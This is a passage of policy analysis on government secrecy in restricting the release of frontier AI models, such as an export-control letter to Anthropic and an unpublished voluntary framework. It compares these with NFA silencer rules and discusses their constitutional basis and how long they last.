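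But because of the secrecy, outsiders could not judge whether the danger was real, and lawyers could not be sure of the legal basis. Working from news reports, Just Security suggested that it was a power to control items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The letter turned out to cite a different provision, about military intelligence.

Secrecy also encouraged suspicion of favoritism. Just Security notes that some people thought the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that theory, since another leading company also had to hold back a model, but it doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order. The choice of trusted partners raised a similar problem, because a security company that gets a new model weeks before its competitors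 has an advantage, and outsiders could not check how officials had chosen the partners.

The government could have acted almost as quickly with less secrecy. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category in the export rules for new technologies that are not yet on the control list. The Commerce Department used it in 2020 for AI software that analyzes satellite images. It could have published the technical features that worried it, applied the control to every company whose models had them, and kept the method for bypassing the safeguards secret. If other models had the same weaknesses, as Anthropic claimed, the control would have covered them too.

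The voluntary framework hasn't removed these doubts, because the administration hasn't published it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer can't easily show that officials have treated it unfairly if nobody outside the arrangement knows the rules.

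### What each system depends on

| | NFA rules on silencers | June letter to Anthropic | Voluntary AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | A statute based on the power to tax | An export-control statute and regulations | An executive order |
| Published standards | Yes | No | No |
| Appeal | ATF, then the courts | Within the department, with limited court review | No known procedure |
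| What the executive can do alone | Stop or resume enforcement | Impose, relax or end the control | Change or abandon the framework |
| How long it lasted | 92 years until enforcement stopped | 18 days | In place since mid-2026 |

The NFA's rules lasted through 15 presidents partly because changing them took an act of Congress. They also relied on the taxing power, the constitutional basis Congress chose in 1934 and never updated, even after courts began to read the commerce power more broadly. An AI licensing law would have a stronger constitutional basis, since developers sell access to hosted models across state lines. A ban on keeping a model file at home would be easier to challenge, for the same reasons as the machine-gun ban. In either case, Congress should state the connection to interstate commerce in the text and shouldn't make a fee the law's only constitutional basis.

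Even a well-drafted law depends on an administration willing to enforce it. Hendrix's order covered only the people in the case, but the attorney general chose to apply it to everyone else. A future attorney general could reverse that choice and seize unregistered silencers. If an administration stopped enforcing a license for open weights, its successor could not recover the files developers had published in the meantime.

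State law has kept part of the NFA system working, because ATF still registers silencers for residents of states that require registration. State law would preserve less of the federal framework for AI. If that framework disappeared, California's SB 53 would still require large developers to report on their safety practices, but not to get the state's permission before releasing a model.
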